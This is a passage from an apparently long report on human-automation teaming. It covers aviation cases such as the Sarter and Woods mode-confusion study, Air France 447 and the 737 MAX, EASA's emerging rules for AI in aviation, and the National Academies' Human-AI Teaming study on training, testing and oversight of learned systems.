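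The contrast between the services is also less sharp than Kahn and colleagues make it. The manual they quote dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had trained. Under a rule in the same passage, sailors should assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF response. A crew following that rule might well have fired at the Tornado.

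After 1988 the Navy spent more than ten years studying how Aegis crews make decisions. It concluded that crews needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and working as a team. Hawley and colleagues later recommended the same kind of practice for Patriot crews. Even so, on 22 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that both aviators ejected safely.

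## Airline pilots and the automated cockpit

Airline pilots have the most developed training for working with programmed automation. They qualify on one type of aircraft at a time, return to a simulator once or twice a year, and are not allowed to carry passengers if they fail the check there. Hawley wanted similar training for Patriot crews. Yet researchers and accident investigators have repeatedly found experienced pilots who misunderstood what their aircraft was doing.

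### Flight modes and mode confusion

An autopilot has many modes, and each controls the aircraft differently. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways of changing altitude in the Boeing 737-300. In the most automatic mode, vertical navigation, pilots type a route with altitudes and speeds into a computer, which works out the climb or descent. In simpler modes, they dial in a single target, such as a new altitude, and the autopilot flies to it. Short codes on the main display show which modes are active.

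The system can change modes without a command from the pilot. Suppose a pilot selects a steep rate of climb and the aircraft begins to slow down. To keep the speed safe, the system switches to another mode, which abandons the selected rate. The climb changes sharply although nobody has touched a control. A pilot who misses the code for the new mode has a wrong idea of what the aircraft will do next, a problem known as mode confusion.

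Pilots can also enter a value while the automation is in the wrong mode. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but they thought the crew might have meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep.

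Sarter and Woods began with a survey of 737-300 pilots at one airline. Two thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent said they did not understand some of its modes or features. Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely to do so. Their accounts are still informative. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control stopped them at 29,000 and they did not correct the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. After the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer steepened it to 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path.

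Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots individually fly a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played both the co-pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers had designed the flight around problems that pilots reported in the survey, so each event tested a particular piece of knowledge. During the flight, they also asked questions, such as which mode codes the pilot expected to see next.

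Routine tasks, such as changing the route, gave fewer than six of the pilots any difficulty. Unusual events went much worse:

- **Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step.
- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** A pilot might need to do this at once to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways of doing it, and seven knew none.
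- **Losing the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway.** The simulator showed the loss by removing symbols from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

Some of this evidence comes from pilots' answers to questions, and a pilot who can't recite the mode codes might still fly safely. Two pilots said they would have held the thrust levers back by hand, but the researchers doubted this because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. But pilots also made errors at the controls during the study. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and forgot to switch on the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

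Experience helped less with the rare events. Sarter and Woods explain that pilots get through ordinary flights with a few familiar modes, so gaps in their knowledge of the others go unnoticed, even by the pilots themselves. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The researchers recommended that airlines keep training experienced pilots, using scenarios that expose such gaps.

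Experienced pilots adapted their use of automation to the situation. They mostly used simple modes near the ground, where typing would take their eyes off the flight, and programmed the computer at high altitude, where they had time. The researchers also concluded that newcomers tended to choose the highest level of automation whatever the situation, but this finding is less well supported. Their own figures show it in only one of three tasks, and in the other two, most or all of the trainees chose a simpler mode.

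### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next, after search teams raised them from the Atlantic almost two years later.

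According to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, meaning the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The version of alternate law that applied that night lacked this protection.

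The less experienced co-pilot was flying. He made wide corrections to the left and right while raising the nose, so the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings and asked him several times to descend, which he did only partly. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell at about 10,000 feet per minute. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, but none of the three men ever mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

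The original fault made the speed on the left-hand display wrong for only 29 seconds and the speed on the right wrong for at most 61. If the crew had kept the aircraft's attitude and thrust roughly constant, they would probably have lost little more than the use of the autopilot for a while.

The fault was hard to diagnose from the cockpit. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but instead of reporting this to the crew, they displayed a rapidly changing list of its consequences. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times, and its commands may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up.

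The stall warning was worse because it stopped when the stall was deepest. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system rejected its readings of the wings' angle to the air, which it needed to give a warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped.

Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but they had never practised it, or flown the aircraft by hand, at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at around 10,000 feet, where the aircraft has more margin before the stall warning sounds, and they knew in advance what would happen. BEA doubted that such sessions could prepare anyone for the surprise of a real failure. Simulators also could not reproduce every combination of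 warnings that a loss of airspeed readings might trigger, and sometimes the exercise showed only an inconsistent speed and no warnings.

The captain had not clearly said who was in charge in his absence, and had implicitly left command to the much less experienced co-pilot. Once the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot took the lead without formally taking command. No regulation required airlines to train two co-pilots to work together without a captain.

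The BEA had studied other flights that lost their airspeed readings in cruise, and found that their crews, like the Air France crew, had often not applied the official procedure. Some took the stall warning for a false alarm. Those flights came to no harm because they stayed near their original flight path, whereas the Air France crew climbed. The Air France crew's failure to recognise the problem was common enough for the manufacturer, the airline and the authorities to have noticed it beforehand.

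On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal took a similar view, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and overturning a 2023 acquittal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reported that the court counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have dealt with sooner, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. In its statement *AF447 flight* (2026), Airbus announced a further appeal and objected that the judgment contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions.

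### Which flying skills fade

The Air France co-pilots lacked practice in something they had hardly ever done. Pilots may also lose skills they once had, a worry Bainbridge had raised about operators in process plants. Research from before the computerised cockpit suggested that some skills fade faster than others. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that pilots who stopped flying for four months could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of what came next.

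Airline pilots watch the automation fly the plane, and watching might help preserve their own flying skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else.

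The pilots still flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet most kept to the assigned course, speed and height. In an aborted landing, they did worst with partial automation. When they steered by hand but left the flight director and autothrottle on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with two of 32 with those aids off too. Casner's team thought the pace of the manoeuvre had overwhelmed the pilots. The team also suspected a problem with the autothrottle, or with how well pilots understood it, during arrivals with the autopilot off.

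The thinking skills were weaker. Without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing with no significant navigation error. Seven were well off the point where they should have given up the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. The pilots could still tune the radios and fly to a beacon, but they failed to look at the chart, work out where they were and prepare the next step, all of which the computer normally does for them.

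The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the alerts that would have identified them. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their altitude. When a blocked probe made every airspeed display wrong, as in the Air France accident, all 16 said something was wrong, but 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which the Air France pilot had not done, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times before they had the problem under control.

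Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots habitually stop following the flight when the computer is navigating, and so lose the skill. The data fit this explanation, but the study had only 16 pilots, and some pilots' minds may wander because they were never good at navigation. No one tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the size of the decline is unknown. The difference between manual and cognitive skills is better supported, because it appeared within the same group of pilots and matches the 1971 results.

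One result is awkward for training departments. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument faults at their airline did no better than those who did not. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults, much as Patriot trainees learned to recognise their scenarios. (A later section asks whether doctors lose skills in a similar way when they work with AI.)

A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots had reached compatible conclusions in a September 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, which drew on accidents, incident reports and observations of ordinary flights. The group found weaknesses in manual flying, including when pilots took over from the automation, and found that mode confusion persisted two decades after the first studies. Some pilots relied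 on automation too much and were reluctant to intervene. But the group also found that pilots regularly dealt with problems that the designers of equipment and procedures had not anticipated, and that aviation depended on their doing so. Accident records alone would not have shown this, because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevent.

### The 737 MAX and the missing page

The pilots in all these cases could have read about the system that confused them, but the crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had much less chance to do so. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

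The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep angles to the air, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made the nose easier to raise than certification rules allowed. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down.

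MCAS took its reading from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain did this more than 20 times before handing over to his co-pilot, who soon lost control.

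Pilots could also stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the tail surface, a step in an existing checklist for a "runaway stabilizer". Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem within seconds and take this step whatever the cause, so it saw no need to tell them about MCAS. It left the system out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the differences from earlier 737s small, because it had promised airlines that their pilots could convert to the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator session. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements by concealing that MCAS could also operate at low speeds.

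The assumption about pilots rested on weak tests. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted movement of the tail surface without simulating the broken sensor, which also set off a false stall warning and messages about speed and height. MCAS also kept stopping and starting, so it didn't look much like the fault on the checklist. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column would halt an automatic nose-down movement of the tail, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS. The mental model that experienced 737 pilots had learned in training therefore no longer matched the aircraft they were flying. Kahn and colleagues, comparing Boeing's and Airbus's approaches to cockpit design, advise manufacturers to justify any departure from their usual design philosophy and explain it to existing users.

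A page about MCAS in the manual might have helped the Lion Air crew, who searched their handbook for an explanation. The evening before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the FAA had issued warnings. That crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface with the hand wheel. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Training would have given both crews a better chance, but the design could still turn one broken sensor into an emergency. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required both a design change and training. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once per event, and every MAX pilot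 had to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again.

### What pilots train for, and what the training assumes

The basic qualification is the type rating, which permits a pilot to fly one type of aircraft or a group of closely related ones. It is based on the assumption that aircraft with the same rating behave alike and that the manufacturer can list any differences. The less experienced Air France co-pilot qualified on the A320 in 2004 and added the A340 and the A330 in 2008 through shorter courses, because Airbus had designed their cockpits and controls to be similar. This saves a great deal of training when the list of differences is complete, but the list for the 737 MAX was incomplete.

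Simulator training and checks continue throughout a pilot's career. The Air France captain had sessions in March 2008, October 2008 and April 2009, and an examiner observed him on an ordinary flight in July 2008. A simulator has to reproduce the aircraft's behaviour, including that of its software, and instructors have to know which failures are worth practising. The simulators of 2009 did not reproduce stalls well, partly because manufacturers had little flight data from beyond the first stall warning.

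Crew resource management grew out of accidents in the 1970s in which someone in the cockpit knew of the danger but the captain did not act on it. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and airlines began to teach pilots to share tasks, state their intentions and challenge one another. The BEA noted that instructors had no common standard for grading these skills. The method works between people because they can explain what they are trying to do. An autopilot displays a mode and a target, so pilots call out mode changes to each other. These callouts help only if the mode codes have fixed meanings that the pilots know.

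Upset recovery means regaining control after a stall or an extreme attitude. After a regional airliner stalled near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people, Congress told the FAA to tighten training. A 2013 rule gave American airlines until March 2019 to teach recovery from full stalls and upsets in simulators, along with flying by hand without reliable airspeed. Simulator makers had to improve their models to allow this training. Upset recovery depends less on the software than any other part of pilots' training because the physics of a stall is the same in any airliner, though pilots still need to know which of the computer's protections remain.

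Manual-flying practice is based on the assumption that pilots can switch off the automation and fly the aircraft themselves. This was not quite true of the MAX, because MCAS, an automated system, worked only when the autopilot was off. Since January 2013, the FAA has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Most of the pilots Casner's group studied practised by steering by hand while following the flight director, which the group thought was probably not enough to keep their instrument scanning sharp.

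All of this training relies on the machine continuing to behave as it did in the simulator. Even programmed systems sometimes varied. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, which required different formats for the same entry. Pilots sent in 54 reports of trouble entering data, often when they were short of time, and in some cases the delay contributed to their missing an assigned altitude. The airline could have listed the differences between versions and trained its pilots on them, but even the developer of a learned system may be unable to list how its versions differ.

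### Europe's rules for AI in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to fit learned systems into this tradition. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) acknowledged that designers may be unable to describe such a system's behaviour fully through requirements, as they would for conventional software. Performance depends heavily on data, and may change with the operating conditions or a model update. EASA sorts applications by the relationship between the system and its user:

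| Level | What the system does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1: assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Decides and acts |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Takes some decisions or actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
| 3: advanced automation | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

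EASA guidance from March 2024 defines two kinds of Level 2 "teaming", cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can redistribute the work as the situation changes, which requires a shared understanding of that situation. Suppose a pilot has to divert because a passenger is ill. A cooperating system might rank the available airports and load the route to the one she picks. A collaborating system might point out that the weather there is getting worse, suggest another airport and offer to handle the radio while she flies. It would also need a way to find out what she already knows. Collaboration therefore requires an interface that does far more than a mode display, and the failures on the A330 and the 737 show that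 even mode displays were hard to get right.

EASA asks developers to define a workable role for the person, including alerts, ways to override the system and recover from its errors, responsibility and training. Users should be able to understand the system's purpose, assumptions and limits, with as much explanation as the situation allows. The agency warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. That question would have been worth asking when Boeing made its assumption about MCAS. Authorities should also ask how the operator will detect declining performance or changes in the data once the system is in service. A simulator check every six months would not necessarily reveal that the software had changed, because it tests the pilot.

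The rules are unfinished. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal would prepare the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that a second one, planned for 2026, would add the specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation. On 3 June 2026 the agency released a draft third issue of its technical guidance. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft adds Level 3, where the person may be somewhere else or absent, and covers further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

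In September EASA still described the specifications as a proposal. Its rulemaking plan lists the regulations on aircrew and on air traffic controllers' licences among those affected, so the second step could also apply to pilot training.

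## Why learned systems change design, training and testing

The US Air Force was asking how crews would cope with changing software several years before EASA raised the matter with aviation authorities. It commissioned the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), one of the fullest studies of how human-systems integration must change when a machine has learned its behaviour from data.

### The Air Force's request and the 57 objectives

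The 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned the National Academies study to help with its research agenda. It was mainly interested in headquarters that coordinate aircraft, ships, satellites and computer networks at once and receive far more data than their staff can read. The terms of reference left out robots and mixed formations of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and put people's effectiveness ahead of computer science.

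Mica Endsley, who devised the three-level model of situation awareness, chaired a committee of eleven that included John Lee, co-author of the standard account of trust in automation. The committee began in May 2021 with nine months to finish. It read the literature, held a two-day online workshop and ran no experiments. Its conclusions therefore rest largely on forty years of research into older automation, and where that research doesn't cover a question, the committee often writes "in the committee's judgment". Several members were human factors researchers, so their call for more human factors research was to be expected.

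The committee set out 57 research objectives. Nine each concern transparency and explanation, how people and AI systems share control, and the methods, measures and tests of HSI. Seven deal with situation awareness, six each with trust and training, five with bias, four with measures and models of team effectiveness, and two with teamwork skills. The committee sorted them into work for the next five, ten and fifteen years but said it could not fully rank them because all were important. The list is therefore of little help to a laboratory that can fund only some of the work.

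### Blind spots, drift and updates

Requirements state in writing what a system must do and which jobs fall to people. According to the National Academies, most earlier work on requirements assumed software that performs the same way every time. Even when such software performed badly, it did so consistently, so engineers could establish whether it met a requirement. The Boeing 737's autothrottle caught out most of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied, but it behaved the same way every time, so a manual could describe what it would do.

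An image classifier whose training has ended will normally give the same answer each time it receives exactly the same image, so repeatability doesn't quite separate learned systems from earlier ones. (Systems that generate text usually add some randomness on purpose.) But the classifier's designers have no rule that tells them which images it will get wrong. The committee calls these unknown weaknesses blind spots. One Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light, and another read 35 miles per hour as 85 because of a little tape on a speed sign.

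Programmed systems have hidden faults too, as the Patriot crews discovered, but the British inquiry could identify the criteria that led the system to classify a Tornado as a missile and say how to tighten them. When engineers find a blind spot in a learned system, they can add examples and retrain it, but then they have to test it again to find out what else has changed.

The second difficulty is concept drift. Suppose smugglers near the coastal radar post described earlier have always used fast motorboats, and the software has learned to label fishing boats harmless. Then the smugglers switch to fishing boats. A fishing boat looks the same on camera as before, but the correct label has changed, and the software still reports "harmless" with the same confidence. The crew's mental model of the software was accurate when they trained but is now wrong, even though the software has not changed.

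The committee's example is an image system, trained on old data, that searches for targets in a new region. In that case the images change more than their meaning does, and software can sometimes flag an image that looks unfamiliar. When the meaning changes, as with a fishing boat full of contraband, the image still looks familiar, so the navy will discover the problem only if someone compares the labels with what boarding parties find.

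Updates are the third difficulty. The Defense Department has traditionally tested components early in development and the mature system later with its users. The committee considers this reasonable for software that stays the same but unsustainable for learned systems. To be 95 per cent sure that the software misidentifies fewer than one ship in 1,000, the navy needs about 3,000 trials without an error, because software that misidentified one ship in 1,000 would pass that many trials only about 5 per cent of the time. If the contractor delivers a new version every month, then strictly speaking the navy needs another 3,000 clean trials each time. Even then, the result holds only for ships and weather like those in the trials.

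The table sets out what follows for the four parts of the work.

| | Earlier practice | What breaks | What the National Academies propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements** | Engineers specify each function and the conditions under which it must work | Nobody can list the cases in which the system will fail, and people acquire the unplanned job of covering for it | Map the limits of both the machine and the people, state how much uncertainty is acceptable, and decide where learned software belongs at all |
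| **Interface** | Displays show the machine's mode, target and output | A mode display does not reveal whether the present case resembles the training data | Show users the system's limits, and where suitable let them vary the inputs to see how the answer changes |
| **Training** | Crews learn procedures for a machine that stays the same | Behaviour changes between courses, and crews expect the wrong things of it | Practise with accurate and inaccurate AI, teach realistic expectations, and keep reviewing the course |
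| **Testing** | Tests finish before the system enters service | A pass may not apply to a new region, later data or the next version | Search for blind spots with users present, test updates before release, and go on testing in service |

The committee found that the Defense Department had no system at the time for checking regularly for drift or for telling operators how well an AI system suited the problem in front of them. It recommended that the Air Force create an AI maintenance workforce, comparable to the one that maintains aircraft, to look after the data, check accuracy and decide when a model needs retraining. It also wanted a register where users could record odd behaviour. This continuing work adds costs in the HSI domains of manpower and training.

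Frequent updates also have an advantage, because developers can respond to users' complaints within weeks, unlike the developers in Ding's account of Patriot. The committee supports short development cycles but cites reviews that found fast-moving teams understood the whole system poorly and tested too little. One of those reviews suggests a longer study of the users' work before the first cycle begins.

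### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

To explain why users' work needs studying even when the software is accurate, the committee cites a screening system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google followed its introduction in eleven Thai clinics and published the results in 2020 as *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In earlier tests on stored photographs, the system had graded retinas about as accurately as specialists. The clinics hoped it would give patients an answer during their visit instead of weeks later.

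Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they could not darken and with a queue outside. The developers had set the system to reject poor images to reduce the risk of a wrong result. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 per cent. A patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day's lost wages. Sometimes this happened even though the nurse could see no sign of disease in the picture. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the possible trip to hospital.

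A test of accuracy on good photographs could not have revealed any of this. Rejecting doubtful images is a sensible precaution for a system with blind spots. It became a problem because of the lighting, the distance to the hospital and the rule for handling rejected images. Beede's group could see these conditions only in the clinics, and could change some of them without retraining the software.

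The system graded nearly four in five images in the clinics, so the National Academies overstate the problem when they write that it "proved unusable" there. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later ran a larger trial in Thailand's national screening programme and reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 that the system was about 95 per cent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The Thai experience better supports the claim that field studies find fixable problems than the claim that accurate systems fail outside the laboratory.

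### Design guides for human-machine teaming

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, offers a method that makes this kind of fieldwork easier. They wrote it for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. It contains an interview plan for learning how experienced users work, instructions for running the sessions, and general requirements that engineers adapt to what they hear. Its ten themes include observability (whether people can see what the machine is doing), predictability, directability (whether they can redirect it) and calibrated trust. At the coastal radar post, for example, engineers might turn a general requirement to show the machine's limits into a requirement to mark every identification made in fog. The guide draws on a literature search from 2016 and 2017, before most people had used conversational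 AI.

A newer method starts from the machine's possible failures. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw the human's and the machine's decisions as two parallel loops and mark each point where information passes between them. At each point the designers ask six things about the machine's output:

- How often is it acceptable?
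- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
- Does a small change in the input produce a large change in the output?
- Does the system take uncertainty into account and report its own?
- Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design?

Larwood and colleagues imagine a system that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller when an aircraft needs to land unexpectedly. If small changes in the data keep reshuffling the recommended order, the controller may not grasp it in time. She may then start to ignore the system, or accept its advice without understanding it. Designers who see this problem early can make the output more stable or warn her when the data are unusual. The method looks useful, but so far they have only illustrated it. It also prepares designers only for the kinds of failure they can name, and can't produce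 a list of blind spots.

Designers seem to worry most about how to present information to users. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, collected concerns from 20 people working on AI assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports in a European project, and compared them with the National Academies' list. Fitting the design to the user came up most often, with 15 mentions, mainly because participants did not know how to present enough information without overwhelming people. Trust had 11 mentions and situation awareness had four. The workshop lasted 25 minutes and the group that named the most challenges won a prize, so the counts are a poor guide to importance. Participants also raised the practical question of which data about the operator a system may lawfully record, which the National Academies barely discuss.

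### Practising with AI that is sometimes wrong

The National Academies' chapter on training starts from methods that work for human teams. In procedural training, people practice a standard response until they give it reliably under stress. Cross-training teaches each member the others' jobs. In perturbation training, instructors disrupt the exercise, for instance by cutting a radio link, so that the team has to find another way to coordinate. In one direct comparison, perturbation training sometimes did better than cross-training.

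The committee acknowledges that no one had shown that these results carry over to teams with an AI member, but it thinks perturbation training is promising because crews should practise with both accurate and inaccurate AI. At the radar post, an instructor might let the software label a tanker as a ferry in fog and watch whether the operator checks by radio. In the next exercise, the software might be right and the radio report false. Crews need both kinds of exercise because people who only see the software fail in training will learn to ignore it. Hawley's group had recommended something similar for Patriot crews.

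The committee also wants training to cover people's expectations of AI. It cites a study by Zhang and colleagues (2021) in which people often wanted an AI teammate to be at least as good as a human one, which the systems of the time were not. A procedure is useful only once operators suspect a fault, and whether they suspect one depends on what they expect. The Air France co-pilots, for example, did not apply a procedure they had recently practised. An operator who believes that the software fails rarely and obviously will have little reason to start the procedure when a mistake is hard to notice.

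The National Academies propose a measure of this mismatch called the over-promise rate. It is the number of situations in which the system falls short of expectations, divided by the number of relevant situations in which people use it. Suppose the radar post's software misidentifies 20 ships out of 200 and the crew expected no errors. The rate is 10 per cent. If 15 of the 20 errors happen in fog, and training teaches the crew not to rely on the software in fog, only five errors still contradict their expectations. The rate falls to 2.5 per cent even though the software hasn't changed. However, a crew that expects nothing from the system would also have a rate of zero, even if it had stopped using the system altogether. The over-promise rate therefore needs a companion measure for cases where the software does better than people expect.

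There is still little evidence about how to teach all this. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people learned an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Participants who received early guidance on using the AI's help formed much more robust teams than those who learned at their own pace, and tended to score higher. But this single experiment used only one task, and it does not show how long the benefit lasts or whether it remains after the AI is updated.

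*Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation for Live, Virtual, Constructive (LVC)* (Holland, Whitaker and colleagues, 2025) argues that military simulations should run the real AI software, because a simplified imitation cannot represent how it performs. By the same reasoning, a simulator running last year's version would prepare crews for a different system from the one they will use. The committee says that training will need constant review as systems change, and that "meaningful" software changes should trigger new tests with users. It leaves later researchers to define "meaningful", although a training department would need that definition first.

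### The report's premises in 2026

The National Academies committee judged in its summary that "for the foreseeable future" AI would be inadequate to operate alone in many complex and novel situations. The introduction gave four reasons: AI was brittle outside its training data, it was poor at perceiving in difficult conditions and at handling natural language, it contained hidden biases, and it had no model of cause and effect. The committee said this list would probably change.

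AI agents now take instructions in ordinary language, ask what the user meant and report what they have done. The committee had regarded language as an obstacle to team training and proposed research on a special human-AI language to replace it. Today's agents can also divide a job among themselves and discuss who should do which part, although the committee wrote that autonomous team members "simply do not understand teamwork-related concepts". Coding agents routinely predict what a change to a program will do, run the program, and revise their plan when it fails, whereas according to the introduction, AI could not simulate the effects of an action or reflect on past ones. AI systems have also solved novel problems, proving mathematical results that people had sought for decades.

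The committee expected that for the "foreseeable future" AI would specialise in narrow tasks, rather like an animal working with a handler, while people kept the adaptive planning. Like the Fitts list, this division of labour has become outdated. As a general statement about AI, it held for about five years.

Other premises have held up better. An agent that writes software can run the program and see whether it works, but a headquarters may not learn for days whether an identification was correct, and an enemy will be trying to deceive it. Success at writing software is therefore only partial evidence of how well an agent will make identifications. Blind spots also remain. A general-purpose agent has so many possible uses that its designers are even less able to list the cases in which it will fail. Models still drift and get updated, and a supplier can now replace one without changing anything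 the operator sees.

An AI system can explain its decisions in fluent language, but as Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues point out, a system's explanation does not necessarily reflect how it reached its decision. The explanation may be wrong even if it is clear and courteous. By contrast, a mode code on an airliner's display is terse but corresponds to the state of the autopilot. Experiments are needed to show how people respond to AI systems' explanations.

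An agent can also use language and still coordinate poorly with its teammates. The National Academies describe experiments in which two people and a software agent controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English but did not anticipate what its partners needed to know, so they had to keep asking. Over time the people came to behave like the agent, and coordination broke down across the whole team. Present-day agents might do much better at this task, but the experiments are still a reason to measure how working with an agent changes people's behavior, since the two people could presumably coordinate with each other when they started.

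Better AI also changes why a system needs an operator. The committee argued that people would have to perform substantial parts of many tasks because machines could not cope with novelty, and that argument is now weaker. It also argued that people bear the legal and moral responsibility and perform better when they are engaged in the work, and those reasons still apply. But the operator may now be supervising a machine that is better than she is at the task, which is the kind of monitoring Bainbridge called impossible. Researchers have begun to treat this as a normal case. *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, reviews what people need to work with systems that may surpass them cognitively.

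### The dispute over "teammate"

The idea that a machine might be a team member long predates these systems. Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues tried to say what it would take in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). In their view, a software agent in a team would have to meet ten demands:

1. Commit to the joint work, keep up a shared understanding of it, and warn the others if it can't continue.
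2. Model what the other members intend and are doing.
3. Be predictable to them, and be able to predict them.
4. Accept direction.
5. Make its own status and intentions obvious.
6. Notice and interpret the others' signals.
7. Negotiate goals when circumstances change.
8. Treat planning as a shared and continuing activity.
9. Help direct attention to what matters, without constant interruption.
10. Help keep down the effort that coordination costs everyone.

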